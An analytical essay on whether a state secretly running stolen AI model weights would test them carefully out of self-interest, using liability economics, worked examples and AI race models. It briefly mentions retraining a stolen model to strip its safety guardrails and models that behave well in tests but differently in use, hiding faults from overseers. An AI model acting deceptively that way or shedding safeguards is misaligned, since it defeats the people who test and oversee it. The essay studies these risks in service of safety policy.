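# Whether a Secret AI Operator's Own Stake in Avoiding Accidents Replaces External Scrutiny

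## The claim that self-interest is enough, and what it would have to replace

A secret operator is a state body that runs a stolen AI model without admitting that it has one. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes vast computing power and a large skilled staff, but the result is a file of model weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to its input. Anyone with the file and enough suitable computers can run a copy. A government that cannot build such a model, or would rather not wait, could steal someone else's.

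Such a government might do harm with the copy on purpose. It might also do so by accident, because AI models sometimes act in ways that neither their makers nor their users intended. A company that sells access to its model works under external scrutiny, meaning checks by people whom the operator neither chooses nor commands, such as outside testers, regulators, courts, researchers and journalists. A secret operator avoids all of these checks. One answer is that this matters little, because an accident would hurt the state that caused it, which gives the state a reason to test the model carefully even without an inspector. On this view, external scrutiny is replaced by the operator's own stake, meaning the losses the operator would suffer from an accident, including exposure of the theft.

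### From theft to secret use

Suppose an intelligence service breaks into a developer's network, or recruits one of its engineers, and copies a model's weights. The developer's copy still works, so nothing appears to be missing. The service moves the file to a data centre it controls, sets up software to run the model, and gives accounts to its analysts, its hackers or its weapons laboratories.

While the model ran only on the developer's computers, the developer could watch for misuse, close an account, forbid a category of use, and correct or withdraw a model that misbehaved. None of these controls extends to the stolen copy. Outside testers can still find faults in the developer's version, and the thief can read whatever they publish, but the testers cannot examine a copy they do not know about. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and by his own account hasty survey of motives,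 points out that a thief could also retrain the model to remove its safety guardrails, so that it complies with nearly any request. The developer's published test results would then be about a different model.

It is harder to say how much the thief knows about the model it has stolen. It has the published research and the weights, which according to Banerjee reveal little beyond the model's architecture (the layout of its network). The weights do not come with the training data, the results of the developer's internal tests, or the engineers who remember how the model went wrong and what they did about it. Banerjee adds that someone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the developer's algorithmic secrets too. A thief that spent months inside the developer's computer network might well have the test reports, though the engineers' knowledge is the hardest part to copy.

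Banerjee also gives reasons for a state to keep quiet about a stolen model. A country short of chips could not compete with the developer on price, so selling access would be poor business. Selling access could also reveal the theft, because a developer can train its model to react to a secret passphrase, then type the passphrase into the suspect service and see whether it reacts. Public knowledge of the theft would also hurt the country diplomatically. Banerjee sees more value in stealing a model that the developer has not yet released. If such a model made AI research five times as fast (an illustrative figure), a lagging country could run it in-house and catch up or pull ahead.

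### The public record on theft

As far as public reporting shows, nobody had confirmed by early December 2026 that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model.

The best-documented kind of copying is distillation, which means sending a model very many questions and training another model on the answers. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of using distillation to extract billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024, partly through a grey market of proxy services. They think the Chinese government likely knew.

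Distillation leaves the weights with the developer, who still receives the distiller's questions. The agencies rely on this when they advise developers to spot suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts get, and share warnings with other firms. The distiller trains its own model and may release it publicly, as DeepSeek did with R1 in early 2025. A state that secretly ran stolen weights would have a model that someone else trained, and neither the developer nor the public would see it in use.

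Criminals have stolen some model weights. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and trains models for other firms, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, attributes the first to a well-known, financially motivated group and reports that the second exposed datasets and "other AI-related data". On the Chinese site DoNews, 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, reports that for a few customers the data included unfinished model weights. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, also lists weights among the data affected. The second intrusion came through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a frontier developer's weights were taken or that a state was involved.

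A state could probably steal the frontier models. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic against RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of that report, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, both companies sit at or just below level 3. That is enough to keep out criminal gangs, but only levels 4 and 5 address skilled government hackers. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. In its own risk report of August 2026, however, Anthropic had put sophisticated insiders, and states that use novel chains of unknown software flaws, "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and had added that no frontier developer does better. The gap in security may last. Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity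 Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, thinks closing it would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting employees' access, which could slow the companies' work on their models.

The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A competent thief would leave the original in place and say nothing, so the public record would look much as it does now.

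### What outsiders do

External scrutiny does several jobs, so it is easy to underestimate what would have to replace it. The most familiar job is making the operator bear losses from its carelessness that would otherwise fall on other people. Courts do this by awarding damages, and regulators do it by halting products. Customers have a similar effect when they read about a failure and leave.

Outsiders also know things the operator does not. A biologist may see danger in an answer that looks harmless to a programmer, and people outside the project will try uses its designers never thought of.

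External scrutiny also helps get bad news past the people it would embarrass. An engineer whose manager shelves a warning can take it to a regulator or a newspaper. A researcher whose salary does not depend on the launch can publish what went wrong, and the manager then has to deal with the unwelcome finding.

A good deal of checking that looks independent does not meet the definition of external scrutiny. A ministry's inspectorate, or a panel of professors with security clearances, may be both expert and honest, but the operator picked them and can shelve their report. A secret operator can have as much of this checking as it likes, and with enough money and cleared staff it could obtain a fair part of the expertise that outsiders would have brought. But it cannot open itself to a court that might rule against it, or a newspaper that might print the story, and remain secret.

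### Why a state might take care anyway

The best reasons to expect an operator to be careful without external scrutiny come from Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked in the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, asks whether AI will make nuclear war more likely, and observes that many of the alarming answers assume armed forces will act against their own interests. A military would have little reason to automate its early warning of missile attack if doing so made an accidental war more likely. Modern armed forces test their systems strictly, and the fear that AI cannot be fully validated is a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Commanders like to keep full control of their weapons, especially those capable of mass destruction. Most importantly, "militaries want their systems to work", and a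 system with large safety flaws does not work well.

If that is right, safety is mostly a part of performance, and a military that neglects it gets a worse weapon. Horowitz considers the objection that armed forces all over the world run software with well-known security holes. He answers that such software works well until somebody hacks it, whereas an algorithm with poor training data can fail without an attack. The algorithm's owner presumably has more reason to fix it.

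Horowitz adds that a state's willingness to take risks depends on how secure it feels. The more confident a nuclear power is in its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less it gains from a machine that is fast but unreliable. He suggests that this may be one reason senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions, and that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers could come from doubts about its ability to retaliate.

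Horowitz is writing about AI for specific tasks in nuclear forces. He sets general-purpose AI aside and does not discuss stolen models. But his reasoning also applies to a service that steals a model, and in some ways more strongly. The service wants the model for a purpose, such as sifting intercepted messages or speeding up its own research, and a model that invents messages or corrupts the research defeats that purpose. On this reading, secrecy gives the service two extra reasons to test. First, an accident could reveal the theft, which an ordinary developer does not have to worry about. Exposure could bring the diplomatic damage that Banerjee mentions and prompt the developer to tighten its security before the service can steal the next model. Second, the service has grounds to distrust the file, because developers who can plant a passphrase that identifies their model may have planted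 other things too.

Horowitz himself attaches conditions to his optimism. Early in the life of a technology, he argues, users often believe that it works better than it does, and they stop looking for its errors. Researchers call this automation bias. One of his examples is the friendly fire by American Patriot missile units in 2003, where operators had false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. Those operators surely wanted the system to work, and wanting it did not save them. With time, on his model, excessive trust gives way to excessive distrust, and then experience brings belief into line with reality. A newly stolen frontier model would sit at the start of that cycle, and a thief who swapped it for a newer one every year might never get much further. (A state with a strong AI industry of its own would start from a better place: Horowitz and his colleague Lauren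 Kahn found that overconfidence goes with low knowledge and experience of AI.)

Horowitz also expects less caution from states that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear strike, naming North Korea and possibly Pakistan, and from autocracies, whose rulers may prefer a machine to soldiers they do not trust. The state with the most to gain from stealing a frontier model is one that thinks it has fallen behind. Such a state does not necessarily fear for its deterrent, but it is closer to the states Horowitz considers insecure than to those he considers secure.

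Horowitz's argument has two further limits that matter more for a thief. First, his examples come from a domain where a state's own stake is about as large as it can get, and he says that trust matters much more for nuclear launch systems than testing does for regular weapons. His argument gives little reason to expect the same care over a model that drafts phishing emails. Second, he does not leave the matter to self-interest. He recommends confidence-building measures, including an agreement for rivals to share information about autonomous military systems and notify each other of accidents, similar to the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. A secret operator cannot give such notice about a system it denies having.

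### A few dozen people in a closed room

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025), a forecaster who once worked at OpenAI, imagines a developer that has built artificial general intelligence (AGI) and hides it for some months. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. A few dozen people would be responsible for making the system safe and for finding out whether they had succeeded. An equally small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to dismiss. They would bring in few outside specialists, because each one might leak the secret. Kokotajlo predicts that the most likely result is an unsafe system that the people in charge believe is safe.

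The people running a secret AI project would suffer from a catastrophic accident along with everyone else. The same was true of the Manhattan Project physicists, who worried before the first atomic test that it might ignite the atmosphere, and who calculated and argued until they concluded that it would not. The episode supports the claim that self-interest is enough, because a secret state project faced a catastrophic risk and checked it. Kokotajlo answers that AI developers will have similar arguments, but with "fewer calculations and more speculation". The physicists could use known laws to work out what a bomb would do to the air, but no comparable laws predict what goals a large neural network will acquire in training. He says that methods for looking inside a network to identify its goals are still at an early stage.

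Kokotajlo wants developers to publish what their internal systems can do and their argument that those systems are safe, let employees criticise that argument in public without prior approval, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access. He writes that this would put "10x-1000x more brainpower" into the safety argument, finding faults and researching how to fix them. The figure is a guess at what openness would add, and nobody has measured the loss from secrecy. For a secret team of thirty, it would mean 300 to 30,000 people. A thousand times as many people will not find a thousand times as many faults, since the first thirty presumably find the easy ones. Kokotajlo also concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, though it would hear from more people.

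Kokotajlo writes about a developer's secret project, and a thief's would be better placed in some ways and worse in others. A developer's leaders may hide their work for fear that their own government will stop them. A state running a stolen model has no such fear, and could in principle clear several hundred specialists where a company would trust forty. But the developer's few dozen would include people who trained the model and could train it again, while the thief's would be new to it. The developer's secrecy also ends when it announces a new capability, which Kokotajlo guesses typically happens three to nine months after the capability first appears, whereas a thief would have no announcement to make.

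### Four conditions

Horowitz's argument is mostly about motive and Kokotajlo's is mostly about ability, so both can be right. A state may badly want its stolen model to be safe and still run an unsafe one. Fear of an accident would lead to a safe model through a series of steps, each of which depends on a condition. Because an accident would hurt the operator, the operator tests the model before relying on it. The tests reveal the faults. The people in charge learn of the faults and hold the model back until someone has fixed them.

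**The operator bears the harm.** Fear of an accident makes an operator careful only to the extent that the operator would suffer the harm. If a model on a hacking mission damages a hospital in a third country, the hospital and its patients suffer first, and the state may never bear any of the harm. Within the state, the agency that runs the model decides how much to test it, but the treasury pays for the damage and citizens live with it. Economists have a standard formula for how care decreases as the operator's share of the harm falls.

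**The operator has time to test.** A state may expect to suffer all the harm from an accident and still skip the tests, because it expects to suffer more if a rival gets ahead. The motives for theft make this condition hard to meet, since an unreleased model is valuable to a thief as long as it stays ahead of what others can use, and every month of testing uses up part of that lead. A regulator can require all competitors to wait together when they operate openly, but a secret operator has to wait alone.

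**The operator hears bad news.** Testers find the fault, but somebody else has the authority to stop the project. The warning has to pass through officials who approved the theft, promised results and may lose their posts if the model turns out to be dangerous. In an open system, a blocked warning can still get out through the courts, the press or a published resignation letter, but in a secret programme using most of those routes is a crime.

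**Self-interest relies on the operator recognising a failure.** Kokotajlo divides failures of AI systems into those that lead the system to try to stop people from noticing and fixing them, and those that do not. Self-interest handles the second kind tolerably well, because the failure harms the operator, who then repairs it. He compares this to the way SpaceX learns from rockets that blow up despite detailed simulations. If a model behaves well in tests but differently in use, the operator doesn't find out until late, and even a frightened operator with unlimited time could pass it as safe. Researchers have deliberately planted faults in models to find out how often testers miss this sort of fault.

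Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and developers who work in the open do not fully meet them either. But meeting one condition well does not make up for falling short on another. Even if an operator would bear all the consequences of an accident, that stake does not help prevent one if the report of the fault never leaves the laboratory.

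## Economic theory: how much care an operator takes when others bear the harm

An externality is a cost of someone's action that falls on other people, so the person acting has no selfish reason to count it. Accidents often create externalities. A firm that blasts rock beside a road loses some equipment if a charge goes off early, but passers-by suffer most of the injuries. Unless the firm has to pay for those injuries, it will spend less on preventing them than it would if it bore all the harm itself. The law addresses this mainly through liability, which makes the firm pay after an accident, and safety regulation, which sets rules for blasting beforehand.

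In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Shavell (1984) asked when the threat of having to pay for harm is enough to control a risk and when society also needs safety rules. A similar question applies to a secret AI operator, because liability works through self-interest. A firm decides how careful to be by comparing the cost of care with the losses it expects to suffer. A secret operator has little to fear from lawsuits, but other losses could also motivate it to take care.

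Shavell's answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether it could avoid being sued, and how much each system costs to administer. A numerical example helps show how much these factors matter.

### What a smaller share of the harm does to care

In the basic model, which Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) explains without mathematics, an injurer spends an amount x on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the sum of spending on care and expected harm. Some accidents will still happen at that level, because beyond it another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

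Suppose an agency runs a stolen model for a year, and an accident would do $1,000 million of harm in all. Without any care the chance of an accident is 10%, and it falls with spending as follows:

p(x) = 10% × e^(−x/10), with x in millions of dollars.

On this curve, each additional $23 million spent on care cuts the risk by 90%. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such a curve for an AI model.

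If the operator bears a share s of the harm, it chooses x to minimise

x + s · p(x) · 1,000.

Another million dollars of care lowers the probability p by about a tenth of its current value, which saves an operator with share s about s · p · 100 million dollars in expected losses. The operator stops spending when that saving falls to one million dollars, at p = 1%/s. Without any care the probability is 10%, so an operator with a share of 0.1 or less spends nothing.

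| Operator's share of the harm (s) | Care ($ million) | Chance of an accident | Care plus expected harm to everyone ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 1% | 33 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 2% | 36 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 3.3% | 44 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10% | 100 |

The last column gives some support for relying on an operator's self-interest. When the operator bears half the harm, the total cost is almost as low as when it bears all of it. The large losses are at the bottom of the table, where the operator stops taking care and the total cost is three times the minimum.

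Bearing only a small share of the harm also affects whether the operator uses the model at all. With s = 0.1, it expects to lose $10 million a year from accidents, so it considers any use worth more than that worthwhile. An operator that bore all the harm would face $33 million in care costs and expected losses, and would drop any use worth less than that.

These results depend on the shape of the curve. If care were twice as effective, so that $11.5 million cut the risk to a tenth, even the operator with s = 0.1 would spend something and bring the risk down to 5%. If care came only in large pieces, such as a separate test facility, an operator with a middling share might buy none. In Shavell's illustration, an accident costs 100, its probability is 15% without care, and moderate care costs 3 and reduces the probability to 10%. Moderate care is worth it for society because it costs 3 and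 reduces expected harm by 5. But an injurer that bore half the harm would expect to lose 7.5 without care and 8 with it (3 for the care and 5 for accidents), so it would not take moderate care.

### Shavell's four considerations and the secret operator

The strongest argument for relying on an operator's self-interest is that the operator knows more about its own risks than an outsider does. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell points out that an authority can hardly know how likely a particular tree is to fall on a particular garage, while the person cutting it down has a much better idea. Similarly, a secret operator knows which networks its model can reach, what tasks it performs and how often it has already gone wrong. An inspector applying general rules would probably require too much care for harmless uses and too little for dangerous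 ones.

Shavell illustrates the size of this advantage with an example in which parties could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Each party knows how much harm it could cause, but the regulator knows only the range and must set one standard for all. If each party has $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of being sued, the threat of having to pay damages works better than the best uniform standard. The standard works better if assets fall to $60,000 and the chance of being sued to 50%. So a well-informed injurer can be safer than a uniform standard would make it, even when it expects to avoid paying for much of the harm.

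That result depends on the parties knowing the harm they could do. Shavell extends the model to cases where the regulator knows something important that the parties do not, and cannot easily explain it because it is technical. If the danger is much greater than the parties think, regulation works better. His real-world examples are health and environmental risks that take medical or ecological expertise to assess. Both cases apply to a secret operator. It knows more than any outsider about what it does with the stolen AI model, but the developer and outside testers may know more about the AI model's faults.

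On ability to pay, a state also looks good at first. In Shavell's model, a party with assets y that does harm h can lose no more than the smaller of the two, and it loses that only if someone sues, which happens with probability q. In the notation of the worked example,

s = q × min(h, y) / h.

A firm with $200 million that did $1,000 million of harm and had an even chance of escaping suit would expect to pay for a 0.1 share of the harm. Economists call an injurer "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay in full. A large state could easily pay the $1,000 million, but the money would not come from the agency that decides on the testing. If the agency's leaders can lose at most their budget and their posts, an accident ten times as bad may be no worse for them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists a related problem, charity hazard, among the things that weaken care. An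 actor that expects the government to bail it out has less to fear from a disaster. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, has private firms in mind, but an agency has even better reason to expect that the government will cover its losses.

The law often deals with judgment-proof injurers by making someone who has control over them pay, as an employer pays for an employee's mistakes. Inside a government, the head of government or the finance ministry could put similar pressure on the agency, but only if they know about the programme, and the more secret it is, the less likely they are to know.

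The possibility of escaping suit is the strongest reason to doubt that an operator's self-interest is enough. Shavell notes that injurers may escape because the harm is hard to trace to its source, appears years later, or is spread so widely that no single victim finds it worthwhile to sue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives much the same reasons why AI companies may invest too little in safety. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), liability can work only if somebody can trace the harm to an actor, which for an AI agent requires a record of its decisions and actions. A secret operator keeps any such record where no victim can see it, and people harmed by the stolen model may blame a criminal gang or the developer whose model it resembles. In the formula, q is then close to zero, and the wealth of the state makes little difference because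 it is multiplied by q.

Economists have remedies for a low q. One is to raise damages. Shavell's *liability for accidents* (2008) explains that if injurers pay for only one accident in four, fourfold damages make their expected payment equal the harm. Another is to tax the dangerous activity itself, which, according to Shavell's *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011), preserves the incentive that injurers lose when they can escape suit. A third is regulation, which applies before anyone gets hurt. But taxes and regulation need an authority that knows about the activity, and higher damages need a court that can reach the injurer, so the secrecy that weakens liability also rules out these remedies.

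Administrative cost slightly favours relying on the operator's self-interest. Shavell observes that a liability system costs money only when harm occurs, while regulation costs money every year. Relying on the operator's own fear of accidents is cheaper still, and it avoids the risk that inspectors could leak information about a secret programme. But in the worked example, moving an operator with s = 0.1 to the best level of care would save $67 million a year, enough to pay for a great deal of inspection. At s = 0.3 the saving is only $11 million, and an expensive inspectorate might not be worth having.

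In Shavell's mathematical model, the threat of having to pay for harm is enough on its own if the injurer is certain to be sued and can pay in full. If the threat is somewhat weaker, the best policy combines liability with a safety rule, which can be more lenient than it would need to be on its own. If the threat is very weak, liability adds nothing to the rule. So even a modest stake can reduce how much external scrutiny an operator needs, but in the model it eliminates that need only under conditions a secret operator does not meet.

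### The cost of being found out

The strongest theoretical argument that self-interest would make a secret operator careful is that an accident could reveal the theft. The operator would then lose something even if no court acted and no victim could sue.

The operator with s = 0.1 loses $100 million in an accident and spends nothing on care. If an accident would also expose the programme, at a cost to the operator of $200 million, the operator would stand to lose $300 million and would behave as if s were 0.3. It would spend $11 million on care, and the chance of an accident would fall from 10% to 3.3%. If exposure cost it $900 million, it would take as much care as an operator that bore all the harm.

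This calculation assumes that every accident leads to exposure. If the operator can hide three accidents in four, the expected exposure cost of an accident is only $50 million. The operator then behaves as if s were 0.15, spends $4 million, and leaves the risk at 6.7%. Exposure would have to cost the operator $800 million to have the same effect as before. This is the same fourfold increase that Shavell prescribes for damages, but nobody can set the cost of exposure.

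The operator can also try to improve its chances of hiding an accident. In the example, being able to hide three in four accidents lowers its expected costs, including care, from $21 million to $14 million a year. It would therefore pay up to $7 million a year for that ability, while the expected harm to everyone else rises from $30 million to $60 million. Once an accident has happened, the operator would pay up to $200 million to keep it quiet, and none of that money would make the next accident less likely.

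A secret operator thus gains from both care and concealment, and will do more of whichever costs less. Some measures serve both purposes, such as running the model on an isolated network, which makes it harder for the model to do damage outside and for outsiders to notice it. Others serve one purpose at the expense of the other. Detailed logs let engineers find out what went wrong, but they would also let an investigator prove whose model it was.

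Ordinary firms already face a milder version of this choice. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that fear of liability can lead firms to bury investigation findings that could serve as evidence of negligence. There are signs of this in cyber insurance. Shavell describes a similar problem in research on product safety. A company that starts investigating a hazard creates evidence that it could have known about it, so it may prefer not to investigate. A state hiding a theft would presumably feel this pressure more strongly than a company worried about damages.

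Exposure cost also depends on how visible an accident is, which may have little to do with how harmful it is. An operator worried about discovery has more reason to prevent a small, conspicuous failure than a large one that nobody would connect to it. Once the theft becomes public, the operator in the example has no secret left to protect, so the $200 million no longer gives it a reason to be careful. It then goes back to s = 0.1 unless external scrutiny replaces that incentive.

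### Expensive care and misjudged risk

So far the operator has paid one dollar for a dollar's worth of care and has known the true risk. Two more numbers relax these assumptions. Let c be the full price of a dollar's worth of care, including the cost of delay, and let k be the factor by which the operator underestimates the risk. The operator now minimises

c · x + s · (p(x)/k) · 1,000

and the chance of an accident becomes

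p = 1% × c × k / s, again with a ceiling of 10%.

Horowitz's argument that armed forces want their systems to work is partly about c. If every dollar spent on testing also yields 50 cents' worth of better performance, care really costs only 50 cents. With c = 0.5, the operator with s = 0.1 takes some care, and the risk falls to 5%. The economics of product safety partly supports him. Shavell separates accidents that hurt a firm's customers from those that hurt strangers. Customers who understand the risk pay less for a dangerous product, so the firm has good reason to make it safe even without liability. An agency that runs a model for its own analysts is in effect its own customer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical model of companies that supply AI to other companies, likewise finds that a supplier can profit from safety even if accidents do not hurt its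 reputation. It also finds that enforcing a minimum level of safety still increases investment in safety.

Strangers have no such influence. Trout's survey of the economic literature concludes that markets do much less to prevent catastrophic accidents to outsiders than to prevent small accidents or accidents to customers. A secret operator improves its own product when it tests whether the model invents intercepted messages. But it pays nearly the full price of testing whether the model might spread into a hospital's computers, even though that test protects someone else.

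Deadlines raise c. If every million dollars of testing also costs the operator half a million in delay, c is 1.5. The cost of delay may come from a rival who is catching up, or from a minister who wants results before a summit. Part of this cost is not a loss to the world as a whole, because another state gains the lead that the operator loses by waiting.

The last factor, k, covers mistakes about the risk. A warning that never reaches the person in charge raises k, because that person then decides using too low an estimate. Missing expertise also raises it, since nobody in the programme may know that a fault exists. Trout adds overconfidence, which he finds common in young industries and sees in frontier AI. But k can also fall below 1, when an operator overestimates the risk. A service that suspects traps in everything it steals might overestimate the risk by a factor of two, and with s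 = 0.5 that would lower the chance of an accident to 1%, the best level for everyone.

An operator might be only moderately bad on each count, bearing half the harm (s = 0.5), working to a deadline (c = 1.5) and thinking the risk is half what it is (k = 2). The chance of an accident would then be 6%, though the operator would believe it was 3%. If the operator still bore half the harm but had no deadline and judged the risk correctly, the chance would be 2%. If all three problems were present and foreign victims suffered more of the harm, so that s fell to 0.3, the chance would rise to 10% and the operator would take no care at all.

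Because the formula multiplies and divides these factors, a larger stake can make up for a modest underestimate of the risk, but only to a limited extent. An operator that bears all the harm but underestimates the risk tenfold spends nothing on care. If it does not know that a fault exists, k is effectively infinite and the size of its stake does not matter.

### When the accident would destroy the operator too

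Some people fear AI accidents that would ruin the operator's own country along with others. The operator's selfish reason to take care should be strongest in this case. Suppose an accident would do $100 trillion of harm, of which the operator would bear $10 trillion. On the same curve as before, the operator spends $115 million on care and reduces the risk to one in a million. If it counted everyone's losses, it would spend $138 million and reduce the risk to one in ten million. The operator therefore takes a great deal of care, but leaves the risk ten times as high as it should be because it ignores the other $90 trillion of harm.

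Liability cannot close that gap. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players deciding when to deploy a dangerous AI and compares them with a planner who takes both players' ruin into account. The paper notes that a penalty for causing the catastrophe is useless if nobody survives to collect it. The penalty has to apply earlier, for example when a player deploys a system without independent safety certification, so someone outside the programme would have to know about the deployment.

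In this example, the operator does far more damage by misjudging the risk than by being indifferent to others. If it thinks the danger is a thousand times smaller than it is, it spends $46 million on care and leaves the risk at one in a thousand. It saves $69 million but unknowingly takes on an expected loss to itself of $10 billion. The example also optimistically assumes that another $23 million always cuts the risk by a factor of ten, however low the risk already is. An operator can learn about ordinary failures by having them, but it has to estimate the risk of an accident like this correctly before the first one happens.

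## Race models: when fear of disaster slows a rival and when it does not

The formula for a single operator treats the loss from delay as fixed, although much of that loss depends on what rivals do. Economists study such rivalry with race models, in which each player decides how fast or how carefully to develop a technology, expecting the others to do the same. Most of these models assume that a disaster would ruin every player, including the one that caused it. They therefore test the claim that self-interest is enough under favourable conditions, since every player has a great deal to lose.

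### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of this kind for AI. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful system. Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

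A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that at e = 0.4, a team regards a rival's success as 40% as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected utility is then about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it loses. The second team therefore benefits from cutting safety if s is greater than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving it a reason to do so. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader wins at that level and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to 40%.

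Stealing the leader's model brings its lead, Δ, close to zero. If the leader knew about the theft, it would have to give up nearly all its precautions to stay ahead. If it did not know, it would keep the precautions that suit the lead it thinks it has, and the thief could overtake it by being slightly less careful.

Secrecy can also make a race safer. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and 67% if both teams know both. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". A thief that keeps quiet at least does not frighten the developer into hurrying. But the thief knows how good the developer's AI is, and the race model does not cover races in which only one side is well informed.

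### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

A bigger disaster does not necessarily make a racing player more cautious. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, whoever deploys first takes the whole prize V with probability π, pays a cost I, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each player D. The two payoffs are

first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D.

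The difference between the two outcomes is πV − I, which does not depend on D, the cost of the disaster. A player that compares only these outcomes deploys at the same point whether the disaster would cost a billion dollars or a trillion. If the player also thinks its system is safer than its rival's, it has an extra reason to go first, and that reason grows with D.

This result assumes that somebody is about to deploy anyway, so a player cannot protect itself by waiting. The paper contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players decide, before any race has started, whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the expected harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. So fear of a shared disaster slows a player only if its restraint makes the disaster less likely, either because its own system is a source of danger or because its rival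 responds by slowing down too.

### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, analyze when developers in a race benefit from restraint. Two developers choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed, which adds one unit of capability a year. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g, slower than full speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable model stays at or below the threshold. Once it exceeds the threshold, both developers face a hazard λ, the chance per year of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits. Racing means advancing at full speed, and pacing means holding back to stay level with the threshold.

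Each developer's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Developers discount future profits at rate r. Suppose the hazard is constant above the threshold and both developers start level with it. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) a year without any danger. Each dollar of current yearly profit is then worth

P = 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

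If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard works like an addition to the discount rate:

R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is at least as good for both when P ≥ R, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

With g = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the hazard has to be at least 0.1 a year, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster in the first year. If r = 0.3 and the hazard is 0.15, pacing is worth five times current yearly profit and racing is worth four times.

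Even then, a developer may keep racing if it expects its rival to race. Fudenberg and Koh find a separate cutoff at which racing stops being an equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither developer would want to change alone). That cutoff is (1 − g)α, or 0.25 a year in the example, which equals the profit growth a developer gives up by slowing down. If its rival slows down too, the developer gets back (1 − g)β because it faces a weaker competitor. A developer that slows down alone gets nothing back, so the danger must be greater for slowing down to be worthwhile.

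| Hazard in the example (per year) | What the developers can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Racing only |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing only |

The top and bottom rows lead to opposite conclusions about whether self-interest is enough. In the middle row, two well-informed developers that would both prefer to pace can still race until disaster strikes. Faster safety research helps because developers lose less by waiting. With g = 0.8, the two cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.1. Even in the bottom row, the leader's best plan may be to race forever if the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and be dangerous in itself.

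### A thief in the same race

A thief is usually a follower, because the developer goes on to train a better model while the thief runs the one it stole. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader holds back and the follower always races at full speed until it draws level. The follower has little reason to slow down, since that would only make the leader less willing to wait. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result.

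In the model, only the more capable system creates risk, so the follower's haste does no damage. This assumption fits a thief worst, because an older AI system with its safeguards removed, connected to foreign networks by people who did not build it, can cause an accident however far ahead the developer is. The model also gives both players the same safety threshold, but a thief may lack much of the developer's unpublished safety knowledge.

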